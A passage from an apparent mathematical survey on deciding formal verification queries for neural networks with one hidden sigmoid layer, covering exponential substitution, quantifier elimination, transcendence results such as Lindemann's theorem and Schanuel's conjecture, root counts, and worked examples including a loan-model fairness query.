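The denominator is positive, and z is at least 1 when x is at least 0, so the output is never below 1/2 on the interval. It equals 1/2 at x = 0, so the property "N(x) ≥ 1/2" is tight. Near 0, the margin above 1/2 is about x³/8, which is roughly one eight-millionth at x = 0.01. At x = 1, the output is about 0.581.

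The substitution requires rational weights. With the weights 1 and √2 and z = e^x, the second neuron would contain z^(√2), and the formula would not be polynomial in z. Chen and Ge describe a method for finding the roots of sums of such powers, with algebraic exponents and coefficients. The Gelfond–Schneider theorem guarantees that the method terminates for the simplest sums. (The theorem states that if a is algebraic and neither 0 nor 1, and b is algebraic and irrational, then a^b is transcendental.) For the others, the guarantee depends on Schanuel's conjecture. The same division appears in research on linear differential equations, where the eigenvalues are the rates in the exponents of the solutions and so correspond to a network's weights. According to Chen and Ge, an early result decides whether certain systems with rational eigenvalues can reach an unsafe state, while later procedures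 for real algebraic eigenvalues assume the conjecture.

### Queries about the output alone

Suppose the property involves only the output and the query restricts x only to an interval with rational endpoints, l ≤ x ≤ u. The interval becomes e^(l/q) ≤ z ≤ e^(u/q), and x no longer occurs in the formula. The query is now a question about polynomials in z, except that some coefficients and bounds are exponential constants such as e^(1/2).

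All these constants are powers of ε = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator of the biases and of l/q and u/q. For example, a bias of 3/D contributes ε³. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) uses the field of all fractions P(ε)/Q(ε), where P and Q are polynomials with rational coefficients. At a rational input, the output of a network with one hidden sigmoid layer belongs to a field of this kind.

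Tarski's quantifier elimination can remove z while treating ε as an unknown, leaving a combination of comparisons between 0 and polynomials in ε with integer coefficients. Since ε is transcendental by Lindemann's theorem, each polynomial is nonzero at ε unless all its coefficients are zero, and the sign of a nonzero value can be found by computing enough digits. Each test therefore ends, so the query is decidable unconditionally.

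The same conclusion follows from the 2008 theorem of Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning, because the sentence "there is a t with D·t = 1, and there is a z such that …", with e^t written for ε, belongs to the single-exponential fragment. The fragment allows z as an inner variable because z no longer appears in an exponent.

A small network with biases shows the calculation. Let B(x) = σ(x + 1/2) − σ(x − 1/2), which has a single hump centred on x = 0, and let the query be whether B(x) reaches 1/4 for some x between −1 and 1. Here D is 2, so ε is e^(1/2), and the interval becomes ε^(−2) ≤ z ≤ ε². The output is

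B(x) = (ε² − 1)·z / ((ε·z + 1)(z + ε)).

Multiplying out the condition B(x) ≥ 1/4 and dividing by z turns it into

ε·(z + 1/z) ≤ 3ε² − 5.

The smallest value of z + 1/z for positive z is 2, at z = 1, which lies inside the interval. A suitable z therefore exists exactly when 2ε ≤ 3ε² − 5. This rearranges to (3ε − 5)(ε + 1) ≥ 0, which is equivalent to ε ≥ 5/3 because ε is positive. This condition no longer involves z, so the answer depends only on comparing e^(1/2) with 5/3. Since e^(1/2) is about 1.6487 and 5/3 is about 1.6667, the output cannot reach 1/4. Its maximum is about 0.245. For any other rational threshold, the calculation also ends with a polynomial in e^(1/2).

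Exact equalities can still occur when exponential constants are present, but algebra alone is enough to confirm them. Shifting the earlier example by 1/2 gives 2σ(x − 1/2) − σ(2x − 1), and the property to check is that its output is at least 1/2 whenever x lies between 1/2 and 1. With z = e^x and ε = e^(1/2), the difference from 1/2 has the numerator (z − ε)³. At the left end of the interval z equals ε, so the numerator becomes (ε − ε)³, which is the zero polynomial in ε. The program can therefore establish that the property is tight without calculating any digits of ε.

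The property may contain quantifiers over outputs. For example, the query "for every y between 0.5 and 0.58, is there an x between 0 and 1 with N(x) = y?" reduces to polynomials in the same way. The answer is yes, since N is continuous and runs from 0.5 to about 0.581.

Queries about rates of change also belong here. Since σ′ = σ·(1 − σ), the derivative of a one-input network is another quotient of polynomials in z. For N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x) it is

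N′(x) = 2z·(z − 1)²·(z² + z + 1) / ((1 + z)²·(1 + z²)²).

No factor is ever negative, so the output never falls as x grows. This property is also tight, because the derivative is 0 at x = 0. A common question about sensitivity is whether two outputs on an interval can ever differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs, for a rational L. By the mean value theorem, they never do exactly when the derivative stays between −L and L on the interval.

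### Queries that tie the output to the input

A property such as N(x) ≤ x compares the output with x itself. The substitution then cannot eliminate x, which becomes a mixed quantity. For N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x), clearing the denominators turns N(x) ≤ x into

(1 − x)·z³ − (1 + x)·z² + (2 − x)·z − x ≤ 0,  with z = e^x.

This formula has integer coefficients and contains one variable and its exponential, so it is in the single-exponential fragment. The root-finding procedure of the previous section decides it and relies only on Lindemann's theorem. The left side is 2 at x = 0 and about −13.06 at x = 1, with one root in between, near 0.515, where the output equals the input. If the weights are fractions, writing t for x/q gives polynomials in t and e^t, and the same procedure applies. Here the formula can include the limits on x directly, without exponential constants.

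Barbagallo and colleagues' algorithm covers slightly more than this, because it accepts formulas in x and e^(h(x)) for any polynomial h with integer coefficients. Every neuron can therefore receive a multiple of the same polynomial, such as x² − x, instead of a multiple of x.

*On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2023) finds the roots differently. After factoring the function, it covers the interval with discs in the complex plane and counts the complex zeros in each disc by a contour integral. Non-real zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so an odd count means the disc contains a real zero. As the discs shrink, each eventually contains at most one zero. The proof that the method terminates uses Schanuel's conjecture for as many numbers as there are independent exponents. With rational weights there is only one independent exponent, and the conjecture for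 one number follows from Lindemann's theorem, so this method also works unconditionally for N(x) ≤ x.

Biases can change this, but a shift of the input removes them if every bias is the same rational multiple s of its neuron's weight. Then wᵢx + bᵢ equals wᵢ(x + s), and using x + s as the variable leaves no exponential constants. The network 2σ(x − 1/2) − σ(2x − 1) satisfies this condition with s = −1/2. A single neuron with nonzero weight always satisfies it, which is why its bias never caused difficulty. Two neurons such as σ(x) and σ(x + 1) have no common shift, so a query that compares their outputs with x contains x, e^x and the constant e.

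The procedure can still isolate roots in this setting, but it needs a new proof that its exact comparisons end. Let t be x/q again, and suppose that two polynomials in ε, t and e^t, with no common factor, are both zero at some t. Eliminating e^t gives a polynomial relation between ε and t, and eliminating t gives one between ε and e^t. With a single exponential and no constants, the same step showed that t and e^t would both be algebraic, which Lindemann's theorem rules out. Here it shows only that each satisfies a polynomial equation whose coefficients are built from ε, which does not contradict the theorem.

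Schanuel's conjecture for the pair (1, t) would give the contradiction. If t is irrational, 1 and t are linearly independent over the rationals, so the conjecture would imply that at least two of 1, t, e and e^t are algebraically independent. But no two of them can be if t and e^t both depend algebraically on ε, and hence on e.

The simplest value of t that illustrates the gap is e itself. Then e^t is e^e, about 15.154, and the proof needs to know that no polynomial relation connects e and e^e. Waldschmidt (2026), in *Strategies of transcendence proofs*, derives this only from Schanuel's conjecture. One can even write a query that depends on it. Let y₁ = σ(x) and y₂ = σ(x + 1) be the two outputs. Since y₁/(1 − y₁) is e^x and y₂/(1 − y₂) is e^(x+1), the condition

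y₂·(1 − y₁) = x·y₁·(1 − y₂)

holds only at x = e. Adding the condition y₁ = r, for a rational r between 0 and 1, gives a query that is true exactly when e^e equals r/(1 − r). For any r that does not satisfy this equation, calculating digits eventually shows as much. No theorem in Waldschmidt's lectures guarantees that every r is of this kind.

That property is artificial, but the obstacle also affects ordinary ones. Take the network σ(x) + σ(x + 1) with x between 0 and 2, and ask whether its output ever reaches the straight line x/4 + c. The output is furthest above x/4 at about x = 1.307, where the difference is about 1.3697. The query is therefore true for c = 1.369 and false for c = 1.37. Setting the derivative equal to 1/4 determines the highest point exactly. There z = e^x satisfies

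(1 + z)²·(1 + e·z)² = 4z·(1 + e·z)² + 4e·z·(1 + z)²,

so e^x depends algebraically on e. If the height of that point were exactly a rational number c, then x would equal four times the difference between the output and c, and x would depend algebraically on e as well. Only the conjecture excludes this. Without it, there is no proof that the comparison of the maximum with c ends for every rational c.

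The difficulty arises only when t is transcendental. If t is algebraic and irrational, e and e^t are algebraically independent by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, without assuming any conjecture. If t is rational, e and e^t are both powers of one number e^(1/m), so a polynomial in e, t and e^t can vanish only if all its coefficients vanish at t or two of its terms have the same power of e^(1/m) and can cancel. Unless the polynomial is zero, only finitely many rational values of t meet either condition, and a program can list and test them. In the last example, the terms in the equation for z contain powers up to e² and z⁴, so two of them can coincide only if x is 0, ±1/4, ±1/3, ±1/2, ±2/3, ±1 or ±2. The highest point is at x ≈ 1.307, which is not one of these values, so its x-coordinate is irrational.

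A general theorem in Waldschmidt's lectures implies that t and e^t are algebraically independent, even when e is allowed in the coefficients, for all real t outside a set of measure zero. This does not help here, because the roots that arise from all possible queries form a countable set, which also has measure zero, so every one of them could be an exception.

The conditional procedure remains usable, since a query on which it ran forever would refute Schanuel's conjecture for two numbers.

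### How often the output can cross a threshold

A one-input network can cross a threshold only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on the number of neurons, not on the size of the weights. The first step in finding this limit is to multiply N(x) − c by all the denominators 1 + e^(wᵢx + bᵢ), which gives a sum of exponentials with constant coefficients. In each exponent, the coefficient of x is the sum of the weights in some subset of the neurons, so k neurons give at most 2^k different exponentials.

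*Truncated Signature Information for Mixed Fractional Brownian Paths* (2026) proves that a sum of M different exponentials, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most M − 1 real zeros, counted with multiplicity. The proof alternately divides and differentiates, much as pseudo-differentiation does. Each round removes one term and lowers the number of zeros by at most one, and the single exponential left after M − 1 rounds has no zeros.

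A nonconstant one-input network with k hidden neurons takes any given value c at most 2^k − 1 times. Wilkie's general theorem guarantees only that the number is finite. The inputs at which the output is at least c form at most 2^(k−1) separate intervals or points.

For two neurons the limit is three zeros, and the running example attains it. The numerator of N(x) − 1/2 is (z − 1)³, so the one zero at x = 0 counts three times. Changing the coefficients separates the three. The network 9σ(x) − 5σ(2x) has the value 2 exactly when

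(z − 1/2)·(z − 1)·(z − 2) = 0,

that is, at x = −ln 2, x = 0 and x = ln 2. At the last of these the two terms are 9·(2/3) = 6 and 5·(4/5) = 4. Once a program has found three crossings for two neurons, it can stop looking for more.

The limit does not depend on the degree of the polynomial in z. With the weights 1 and 1000, the numerator has degree 1001 but contains only the powers 0, 1, 1000 and 1001, so it has at most three positive roots. The limit becomes loose for many neurons, reaching 1,048,575 for 20, but it is much lower when the weights are small whole numbers. If each of the 20 weights is 1 or 2 in absolute value, the subset sums lie among at most 41 consecutive integers, so the output takes any given value at most 40 times.

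The signs of the coefficients give a sharper count. By Descartes' rule for real exponents, which *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials* (2026) states and proves, the number of zeros is at most the number of sign changes in the coefficients, taken in order of their exponents. Laguerre's theorem, the starting point of *A rule of signs for real exponential polynomials*, adds that the two numbers differ by an even amount. For σ(x) + σ(2x) = c, with c between 0 and 2, the numerator is

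(2 − c)·z³ + (1 − c)·z² + (1 − c)·z − c.

The first coefficient is positive, the last is negative and the two in the middle are equal, so the signs change exactly once and the equation has exactly one solution for each such c. For N(x) = 1/2, the coefficients 1, −3, 3 and −1 change sign three times, which allows one or three zeros, counted with multiplicity.

These counts require no number theory and hold for any biases. They also give a simple test of equivalence. The difference between two networks with k and m hidden neurons is a network with k + m hidden neurons, so if the two agree at 2^(k+m) different inputs, they agree everywhere. At rational inputs, agreement is an equality between fractions in ε, which can be confirmed algebraically.

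When the query relates the output to x, the coefficients of the exponentials have the form a + b·x instead of being constant, and removing each term takes two differentiations instead of one. *Truncated Signature Information for Mixed Fractional Brownian Paths* gives a limit of 2K − 1 zeros for K exponentials of this kind, so the equation N(x) = x has at most 2^(k+1) − 1 solutions for k neurons. For one neuron the limit is three, which is reached by the equation 6σ(t) = 3 + t, from the single neuron with tripled weights. A program can use these limits to determine when it has found every root, but not to distinguish a double root from two roots that lie close together. The conditional procedure needs Schanuel's conjecture to make that distinction.

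### Straight lines through networks with many inputs

Networks used in practice have many inputs, but some questions about them concern only one direction. Let a be an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and let d be a direction, written as a list of the same length. The inputs a + t·d, for real t, form a straight line through a. The slice of the network N along this line is the function N(a + t·d) of the single number t.

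With one hidden layer, a slice is again a one-input network of the kind just treated. A neuron with the weights w and the bias b receives

w·(a + t·d) + b = (w·d)·t + (w·a + b),

where w·d stands for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Along the line, its weight is w·d and its bias is w·a + b. Both are rational if a and d are. The slice has as many hidden neurons as the whole network and the same output weights, however many inputs there were. The running example is itself a slice. On the diagonal x₁ = x₂ = x, the two-input network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) becomes 2σ(x) − σ(2x).

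One natural direction is a change in brightness, which adds the same amount t to every pixel. Every entry of the list d is then 1, and a neuron's new weight is the sum of its old weights. For example, suppose an image has three pixels, a = (0.2, 0.4, 0.8), and a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75 and bias −0.5. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum at the original image is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the neuron's output is σ(t + 0.1). A neuron whose weights add up to 0 has the same output at every brightness.

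Another useful line joins two inputs. If d is the second input minus the first, then t = 0 gives the first input, t = 1 gives the second, and values in between give mixtures of the two. For a loan model, the line might join two applicants, or vary one applicant's income while keeping every other feature fixed. A path made of several straight segments requires one query per segment.

Whether a classifier keeps the same label along such a line depends only on its outputs. For each rival label, the query is whether the rival's score is at least as high as the original label's for some t in the interval. The difference between the two scores is a one-input network with the same hidden neurons, so every such query is decidable unconditionally. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, each of the nine queries still has only one variable.

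Finding the size of the smallest brightness change that alters the label does not require a mixed query. The change is larger than 0.05 if the label stays the same for every t between −0.05 and 0.05, and not otherwise. In this query, t appears on its own only in the limits, which become exponential constants. Repeating the query with other rational limits brackets the smallest change as closely as desired.

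The situation is different when the property compares the output with t, as in whether the score ever moves more than 2·|t| from its original value. The variable t is then mixed. The biases w·a + b depend on the image, so the slice usually contains exponential constants, even if the original network had no biases. These constants disappear only if the new biases happen to be proportional to the new weights, so termination for such a query usually depends on Schanuel's conjecture for the pair (1, t/q). Checking a stronger property avoids this dependence. If the derivative of the score along the line stays between −2 and 2, the score cannot move more than 2·|t| from its original value, and whether the derivative stays in that range is an unconditional query. If the derivative leaves that range, the original question remains open.

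A counterexample found on a slice is a counterexample for the whole network, because every point on the line within the allowed range is an allowed input. If the violation is strict, some nearby rational t gives a counterexample that can be written exactly. A proof on a slice covers only that line, and no finite number of lines covers a square, let alone a box in 784 dimensions. For the two-input network from the first section, σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), the output along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is σ(2t) − 1/2, which rises only to about 0.381. Along the edge from (0, 0) to (0, 1) it is 2σ(t) − 1, which reaches about 0.462. The diagonal is therefore safe for the threshold 0.46, but the square as a whole is not.

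### Slices of networks with more layers

Every output-only query about a slice is decidable unconditionally if the network has one sigmoid layer and all its other hidden layers use ReLU. ReLU layers before the sigmoid layer compute functions of t made of finitely many straight pieces, with rational slopes and breakpoints. On each piece, every sigmoid neuron receives a rational multiple of t plus a rational constant, so one can treat each piece as a separate one-input query. ReLU layers after the sigmoid layer add only case distinctions between polynomials in z. This guarantee can fail if a skip connection carries the input past the sigmoid layer to a later layer, because t then occurs outside the exponentials again.

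Suppose a classifier with a hidden sigmoid layer also has a sigmoid on its output neuron, so that it reports the probability σ(N(t)), and the query is whether this can reach 1/2. Since σ is increasing and σ(0) = 1/2, the query becomes N(t) ≥ 0, which can be decided unconditionally. With a cutoff of 0.8 it becomes N(t) ≥ ln 4, which adds a logarithm to the exponential constants. A proof that the comparison always ends would then need e and ln 4 to be algebraically independent, which follows from Schanuel's conjecture for the pair (1, ln 4) but not from Lindemann's theorem. If the biases are zero and the query restricts only the sign of t, no exponential constants occur. The formula then contains only z and the transcendental number ln 4, and the unconditional argument applies with ln 4 in place of ε.

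A second hidden layer of sigmoid neurons puts one exponential inside another. If a neuron in that layer receives σ(t), its output contains e^(σ(t)), which becomes e^(z/(1+z)) when we substitute z = e^t. The substitution replaces the inner exponential with an ordinary variable but leaves the outer one, with z in its exponent. Each further sigmoid layer adds another level of nesting.

The same layering occurs in graph neural networks, which calculate a number for each vertex of a graph from its neighbours' numbers. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, Kojelis and Lutz prove that such networks, with a fixed number of layers and integer weights, can assign different numbers to any two vertices that a standard colouring test separates in that number of rounds. The simplest version of their proof uses the exponential function as the activation. Each value in one layer is then a product of exponentials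 of values from the previous layer, and the proof applies the conjecture again at every layer.

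## Several inputs and one hidden layer: queries that reduce to polynomials

A slice covers one line through the input space, but a robustness query usually concerns a whole box. Take the network

M(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. On the diagonal x₁ = x₂ it is the running example of the previous section. On the full square its formula contains e^(x₁), e^(x₂) and e^(x₁+x₂). The single-exponential fragment allows only the outermost variable in an exponent, and here there are two variables in exponents, neither of which determines the other. The query is therefore outside the fragment. If the property concerns only the output, however, an exponential substitution for each input still turns the query into a question about polynomials.

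### The substitution in two variables

Set a = e^(x₁) and b = e^(x₂). Then e^(x₁+x₂) is the product ab, so the third neuron needs no variable of its own. The inputs lie in the unit square exactly when a and b lie between 1 and e. Suppose the property to check is that the output is at least 1/2 on the whole square. In the new variables the output is

M = a/(1 + a) + b/(1 + b) − ab/(1 + ab).

Subtracting 1/2 and using a common denominator leaves the numerator a²b² − a²b − ab² + a + b − 1. This factors, which gives

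M − 1/2 = (ab − 1)(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + ab)).

On the square, a, b and ab are all at least 1, so no factor is negative and the property holds. The output equals 1/2 wherever x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, so the bound is tight along two edges of the square. At (1, 1), the output is about 0.581. The property can fail just outside the square. At x₁ = −0.1, x₂ = 1, only the factor a − 1 is negative, and the output is about 0.495.

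Quantifier elimination gives the same answer without requiring anyone to factor the numerator first. For any fixed a above 1, the numerator is a quadratic in b that is negative only between its roots, 1/a and 1. Since b is at least 1, the numerator is never negative. For a = 1, it is zero for every b. Therefore, no allowed values of a and b give a counterexample.

### The theorem in *Verisig*

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for checking systems controlled by a neural network and proves a general theorem of this kind. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and rational weights. Each input ranges over an interval, and the property can be any formula about the outputs in Tarski's language. The proof rewrites the query as a sentence without exponentials.

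- Let d be a common denominator of the weights in the hidden layer, and set z_j = e^(x_j/d) for each input x_j.
- A neuron with the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the bias β then contains the exponential e^β · z₁^(dw₁) ⋯ zₙ^(dwₙ), which is a constant times a monomial. With the weights 1/2 and −2/3 and the bias 1/4, for example, d is 6 and the exponential is e^(1/4) · z₁³ · z₂^(−4).
- Negative powers disappear with an extra variable for each reciprocal. If z₂v₂ = 1, then z₂^(−4) is v₂⁴.
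- Because the exponential function is increasing, the limits l ≤ x_j ≤ u become e^(l/d) ≤ z_j ≤ e^(u/d).
- Multiplying by the denominators, which are positive, leaves only polynomials.

(Ivanov and colleagues take d to be the product of all the denominators and use e^(−x_j/d) in place of e^(x_j/d), but neither choice affects the argument.)

The result still contains the constants e^β, e^(l/d) and e^(u/d). Tarski's procedure accepts rational coefficients, so the theorem also requires all these constants to be rational.

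### What the side condition excludes

By Lindemann's theorem, e^β is transcendental for every rational β except 0. If the biases and limits are rational, the side condition therefore forces all of them to be 0. The box is then just the origin, where every hidden neuron outputs 1/2, so the theorem as stated decides no interesting query with rational biases and limits. It doesn't cover M on the unit square, because the upper limit 1 becomes e, which is transcendental. It applies when the biases and limits are suitable logarithms, for instance if the inputs of M range from 0 to ln 3.

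Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because, they say, one can change a network's weights by arbitrarily small amounts to meet it. The weights are already rational, so the biases and the limits are actually what must change. The new biases would be logarithms of rational numbers, which are irrational unless they are 0, so floating-point numbers could not represent the altered network exactly.

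More importantly, under this reply the theorem decides a query about a different network on a different box. That may be good enough for a property with a safety margin. Shifting a bias by δ changes a sigmoid's output by at most δ/4, so a proof for the altered network carries over to the original if its margin exceeds the total effect of the changes. If the property is tight, with no margin, even a small alteration can reverse the answer.

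To see this happen, shift both inputs of M by 1/2. The resulting network is

S(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ − 1/2) + σ(x₂ − 1/2) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with both inputs now between 1/2 and 1. Its output is at least 1/2 on this square, with equality wherever x₁ = 1/2 or x₂ = 1/2. The formula contains the constants e^(1/2), about 1.64872, and e, about 2.71828. Suppose that we replace them by rational numbers A and B. Along the edge where a = A, the altered network satisfies

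S − 1/2 = b/(b + A) − b/(b + B/A),

which is nonnegative exactly when B is at least A². Rounding to four decimals gives A = 1.6487 and B = 2.7183. Since A² is about 2.71821, the property remains true. Cutting off after four decimals gives the same A but B = 2.7182, and the property becomes false. The output at the corner is then about one millionth below 1/2.

The problem comes from approximating e^(1/2) and e separately, which breaks the relation e = (e^(1/2))². If B were exactly A², the altered property would be true for any A above 1.

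### Keeping the constant as a parameter

The theorem can be repaired to keep this relation exact. No one appears to have published the repaired version, but it follows in a few steps from known results.

We assume that the weights, biases and limits are all rational. As with one input, every exponential constant is then a power of a single number ε = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator of the biases and of the limits divided by d. The query is true exactly when there are positive numbers z₁, …, zₙ that satisfy certain polynomial conditions whose coefficients are integer polynomials in ε.

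Both proofs for one input carry over. In the first, we replace ε with p and eliminate z₁, …, zₙ. The result is valid for every positive p and consists of comparisons between 0 and integer polynomials in p. At p = ε, we can find the sign of each nonzero polynomial by approximation, so every such query is decidable unconditionally. The second proof, from the theorem of Achatz and colleagues, uses z₁, …, zₙ as inner variables.

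The set of inputs doesn't have to be a box. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a more general theorem might relax the interval limits, and the substitution allows any linear inequality with rational coefficients. If c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ r, and d is also a common denominator of the coefficients c_j, then applying the exponential function to both sides gives

z₁^(dc₁) ⋯ zₙ^(dcₙ) ≤ e^r,

which compares a monomial with a constant. In the variables of the first example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 becomes ab ≤ e, and 2x₁ ≤ 3x₂ becomes a² ≤ b³. Adding the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 to the query about M cuts the square down to a triangle. The output is then largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, where it is about 0.514.

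The reduction therefore covers robustness queries that limit the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, and those that limit each change separately. It does not cover queries that limit the Euclidean distance, because x₁² + x₂² becomes (ln a)² + (ln b)², which is not a polynomial in a and b.

### Two applicants with similar incomes

The loan model from the section on single neurons has the output σ(2x + g/2 − 1) for income score x and sensitive feature g. Suppose one applicant has g = 0 and score x, another has g = 1 and score x′, and the scores differ by at most 0.05. The query is whether the second applicant's output can exceed the first's by at least 0.15. The single-exponential procedure does not cover this query directly, but two copies of a one-hidden-layer network, side by side, form another such network, and the condition on the scores is linear.

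Set a = e^(2x), b = e^(2x′) and ε = e^(1/10). The two outputs are a/(a + ε¹⁰) and b/(b + ε⁵), and the condition x′ − x ≤ 0.05 becomes b ≤ ε·a. The second output grows with b, so for a given a the gap is widest when b = ε·a, where it equals

a/(a + ε⁴) − a/(a + ε¹⁰).

The gap is largest at a = ε⁷, where it equals (ε³ − 1)/(ε³ + 1), so it can reach 3/20 exactly when 17ε³ − 23 ≥ 0. Since ε³ is about 1.3499, the left side is about −0.05, and the answer is "no". The widest gap is about 0.149, between applicants with scores 0.35 and 0.40.

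The last step also shows when it is safe to alter a network in the way Ivanov and colleagues propose. Elimination leaves finitely many nonzero polynomials in p. Since ε is not a root of any of them, the answer to the query is the same for every p in some interval around ε. Any rational number r in that interval can replace ε, as long as every constant becomes the matching power of the same r. In the loan query, 17p³ − 23 has its root at about 1.1060, while ε is about 1.1052, so r = 1.105 gives the right answer and r = 1.11 the wrong one. Determining how close r must be requires either the polynomials from the elimination or a general bound on how near to ε their roots can lie.

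### A theory with a transcendental constant

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti study a theory that contains this kind of constant. Each of its sentences has the form "there are real numbers that satisfy these conditions." The conditions can compare polynomials in the variables and a fixed positive number ξ, and they can require a variable to be an integer power of ξ, such as ξ³ or ξ^(−2). The theory is decidable if ξ is transcendental and a program can compute its digits. With ξ = ε, a repaired network query is a sentence of this theory, provided the property adds no "for all."

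The proof depends on whether ξ is algebraic or transcendental. No algorithm can decide the theory given only a program that produces digits of ξ, because it could not even determine whether ξ equals 2. Lindemann's theorem shows that every power of e with a nonzero rational exponent is transcendental.

For ξ = e^η, with η a fixed algebraic number, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti bound the running time by 2^(2^(2^q)), where q is a polynomial in the length of the sentence. Most of this time goes to searching through integer powers of ξ. Network queries with real inputs contain ξ only as a constant, so deciding them doesn't require this search.

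A problem about stochastic games shows how much this saves. In these games, two players and random events move a token between states, each with a reward. The entropic risk of a strategy measures its total reward, giving extra weight to bad outcomes by averaging an exponential of the reward. In *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) reduced the question of whether this risk passes a threshold to a system with one unknown for each state. They noticed that every exponent in the system is a constant, but when the base of the exponential was e, they still knew of no way to decide the question without the full theory of the real exponential field, and so without assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

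Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti removed the need for the conjecture two years later. They write all the constants as powers of one root of a fixed number and then proceed as in the repair for networks. The calculation takes at most exponential time, 2^q in the notation above, and the same bound holds for network queries. The fixed number can be e in every query, with its root p defined by p^D = e and p > 0. Extra variables for repeated squares keep the formula short even when the exponents are large. A query about a network with one hidden sigmoid layer is then decidable in time exponential in the query's length, if the property has no quantifiers of its own.

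### How many digits the signs require

The time bound needs a known minimum distance from zero, like the number 1/T in the section on single neurons. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti call it a root barrier. It applies to P(ξ) for every integer polynomial P that is not zero at ξ, and it depends only on the degree of P and the size of its coefficients. For ξ = e^η they take such a limit from a 1978 paper by Waldschmidt. If P has degree m and its largest coefficient is H in absolute value, then P(ξ) is at least e^(−B) in absolute value, where B is at most a constant times

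m² · (ln m)³ · ln H · (ln ln H)².

The number of digits needed is roughly proportional to B, so it a little more than doubles when the coefficients have twice as many digits, and a little more than quadruples when the degree doubles. In the journal version of their paper, from November 2026, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti prove in full that the resulting sign test is correct and runs in polynomial time.

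This is a worst case, and real queries may need far less. In the loan query, four digits of ε were enough. The degrees and coefficients that elimination produces are a greater concern, because they can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

De Moura and Passmore's *Computation in Real Closed Infinitesimal and Transcendental Extensions of the Rationals* describes a library for this arithmetic, which calculates exactly with numbers built from e, π and roots of polynomials. The library stores an expression in e as a fraction of two polynomials, treating e as an unknown, and finds its sign by narrowing an interval around the value until the interval excludes 0. The paper contrasts this with MetiTarski, a theorem prover that replaces such constants with upper and lower bounds of a fixed accuracy. Those bounds work for many engineering problems but fail when an inequality is tight.

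The library relies on its user to guarantee that each new constant is transcendental over the numbers already present. De Moura and Passmore give the example of π and √π. Each is transcendental over the rationals, but √π is a root of x² − π, so it is not transcendental once π is present. If a user declares both as independent constants, the sign calculation may never end.

The same mistake is easy to make with a network. The formula for S contains both e^(1/2) and e. To check the property along the edge, a program that treated them as unrelated constants s and c would have to find the sign of c − s². Because this value is exactly 0, the program would narrow the interval around it forever. Entering e as the constant and e^(1/2) as the positive root of x² − e avoids this, as does using only ε = e^(1/2) and writing e as ε².

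### Other queries that reduce to polynomials

Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer for networks with smooth activation functions. The repaired theorem provides one for networks with a single hidden sigmoid layer. The algorithm can check whether one output passes a threshold or whether one of a classifier's scores exceeds all the others. The property can also include products of outputs or quantifiers over them.

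Rates of change are covered too, as they are with one input. For M, the derivative with respect to x₁ is

a(b − 1)(a²b − 1) / ((1 + a)²(1 + ab)²).

No factor is negative on the unit square, so the output never falls as x₁ grows. This property is also tight, since the derivative is 0 along the edge x₂ = 0. A bank could use such a query to check that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score with the other features fixed.

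As on a slice, ReLU layers can come before or after the sigmoid layer. If k ReLU neurons come before it, each can be active or inactive, which gives at most 2^k cases. Linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the inputs in each case, and every sigmoid neuron receives a linear function of those inputs. Each case is therefore a separate query of the kind already covered.

Some inputs can be whole numbers, such as the number of loans that an applicant has repaid. If their range is bounded, one can try every value. If there is no upper limit, one can use the integer powers in Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti's theory. When x_j is an integer, z_j = e^(x_j/d) is an integer power of e^(1/d), a condition the theory can express directly. One such query is whether M can be 0.58 or less when both inputs are positive whole numbers. It cannot, because M grows with both inputs when they are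 positive, and its value at (1, 1) is about 0.5813.

All these queries have separate conditions on the inputs and the outputs. A property such as M ≥ x₁/2 combines the two, so the formula contains both a and x₁ = ln a.

The restriction to one hidden layer is harder to relax. Ivanov and colleagues note that their proof does not extend to several hidden layers, because exponentials remain in the formula. They do not consider this too restrictive, since networks with one hidden layer are still universal approximators, able to approximate any continuous function on a box as closely as desired. This is a good argument for someone who is still choosing a design and wants a network that is easier to verify, but it helps much less with a deep network already in use. A shallow network that imitates the deep one closely may need many more neurons, and a proof about the imitation applies to the original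 network only if the safety margin is larger than the approximation error.

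## Where several independent exponentials remain

The exponential substitution is not enough when a property compares the output with the inputs, because those inputs then appear both inside and outside the exponentials. The unconditional methods described so far can handle one such quantity if the formula contains no exponential constants. They do not apply when there are two, even if the property is easy to prove by hand.

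Take M(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) again, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the property

M(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1/2 + x₁·x₂·(x₁ + x₂)/16.

In terms of tanh, the factorization of M − 1/2 from the previous section is ½·tanh(x₁/2)·tanh(x₂/2)·tanh((x₁ + x₂)/2). For u ≥ 0, tanh(u) is at most u, because both are 0 at u = 0 and the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. Replacing each tanh(u) by u turns the product into x₁·x₂·(x₁ + x₂)/16, which proves the bound. At (1, 1) the output is about 0.581 and the bound is 0.625. The output and the bound both equal 1/2 where x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, so the bound is tight along two edges of the square.

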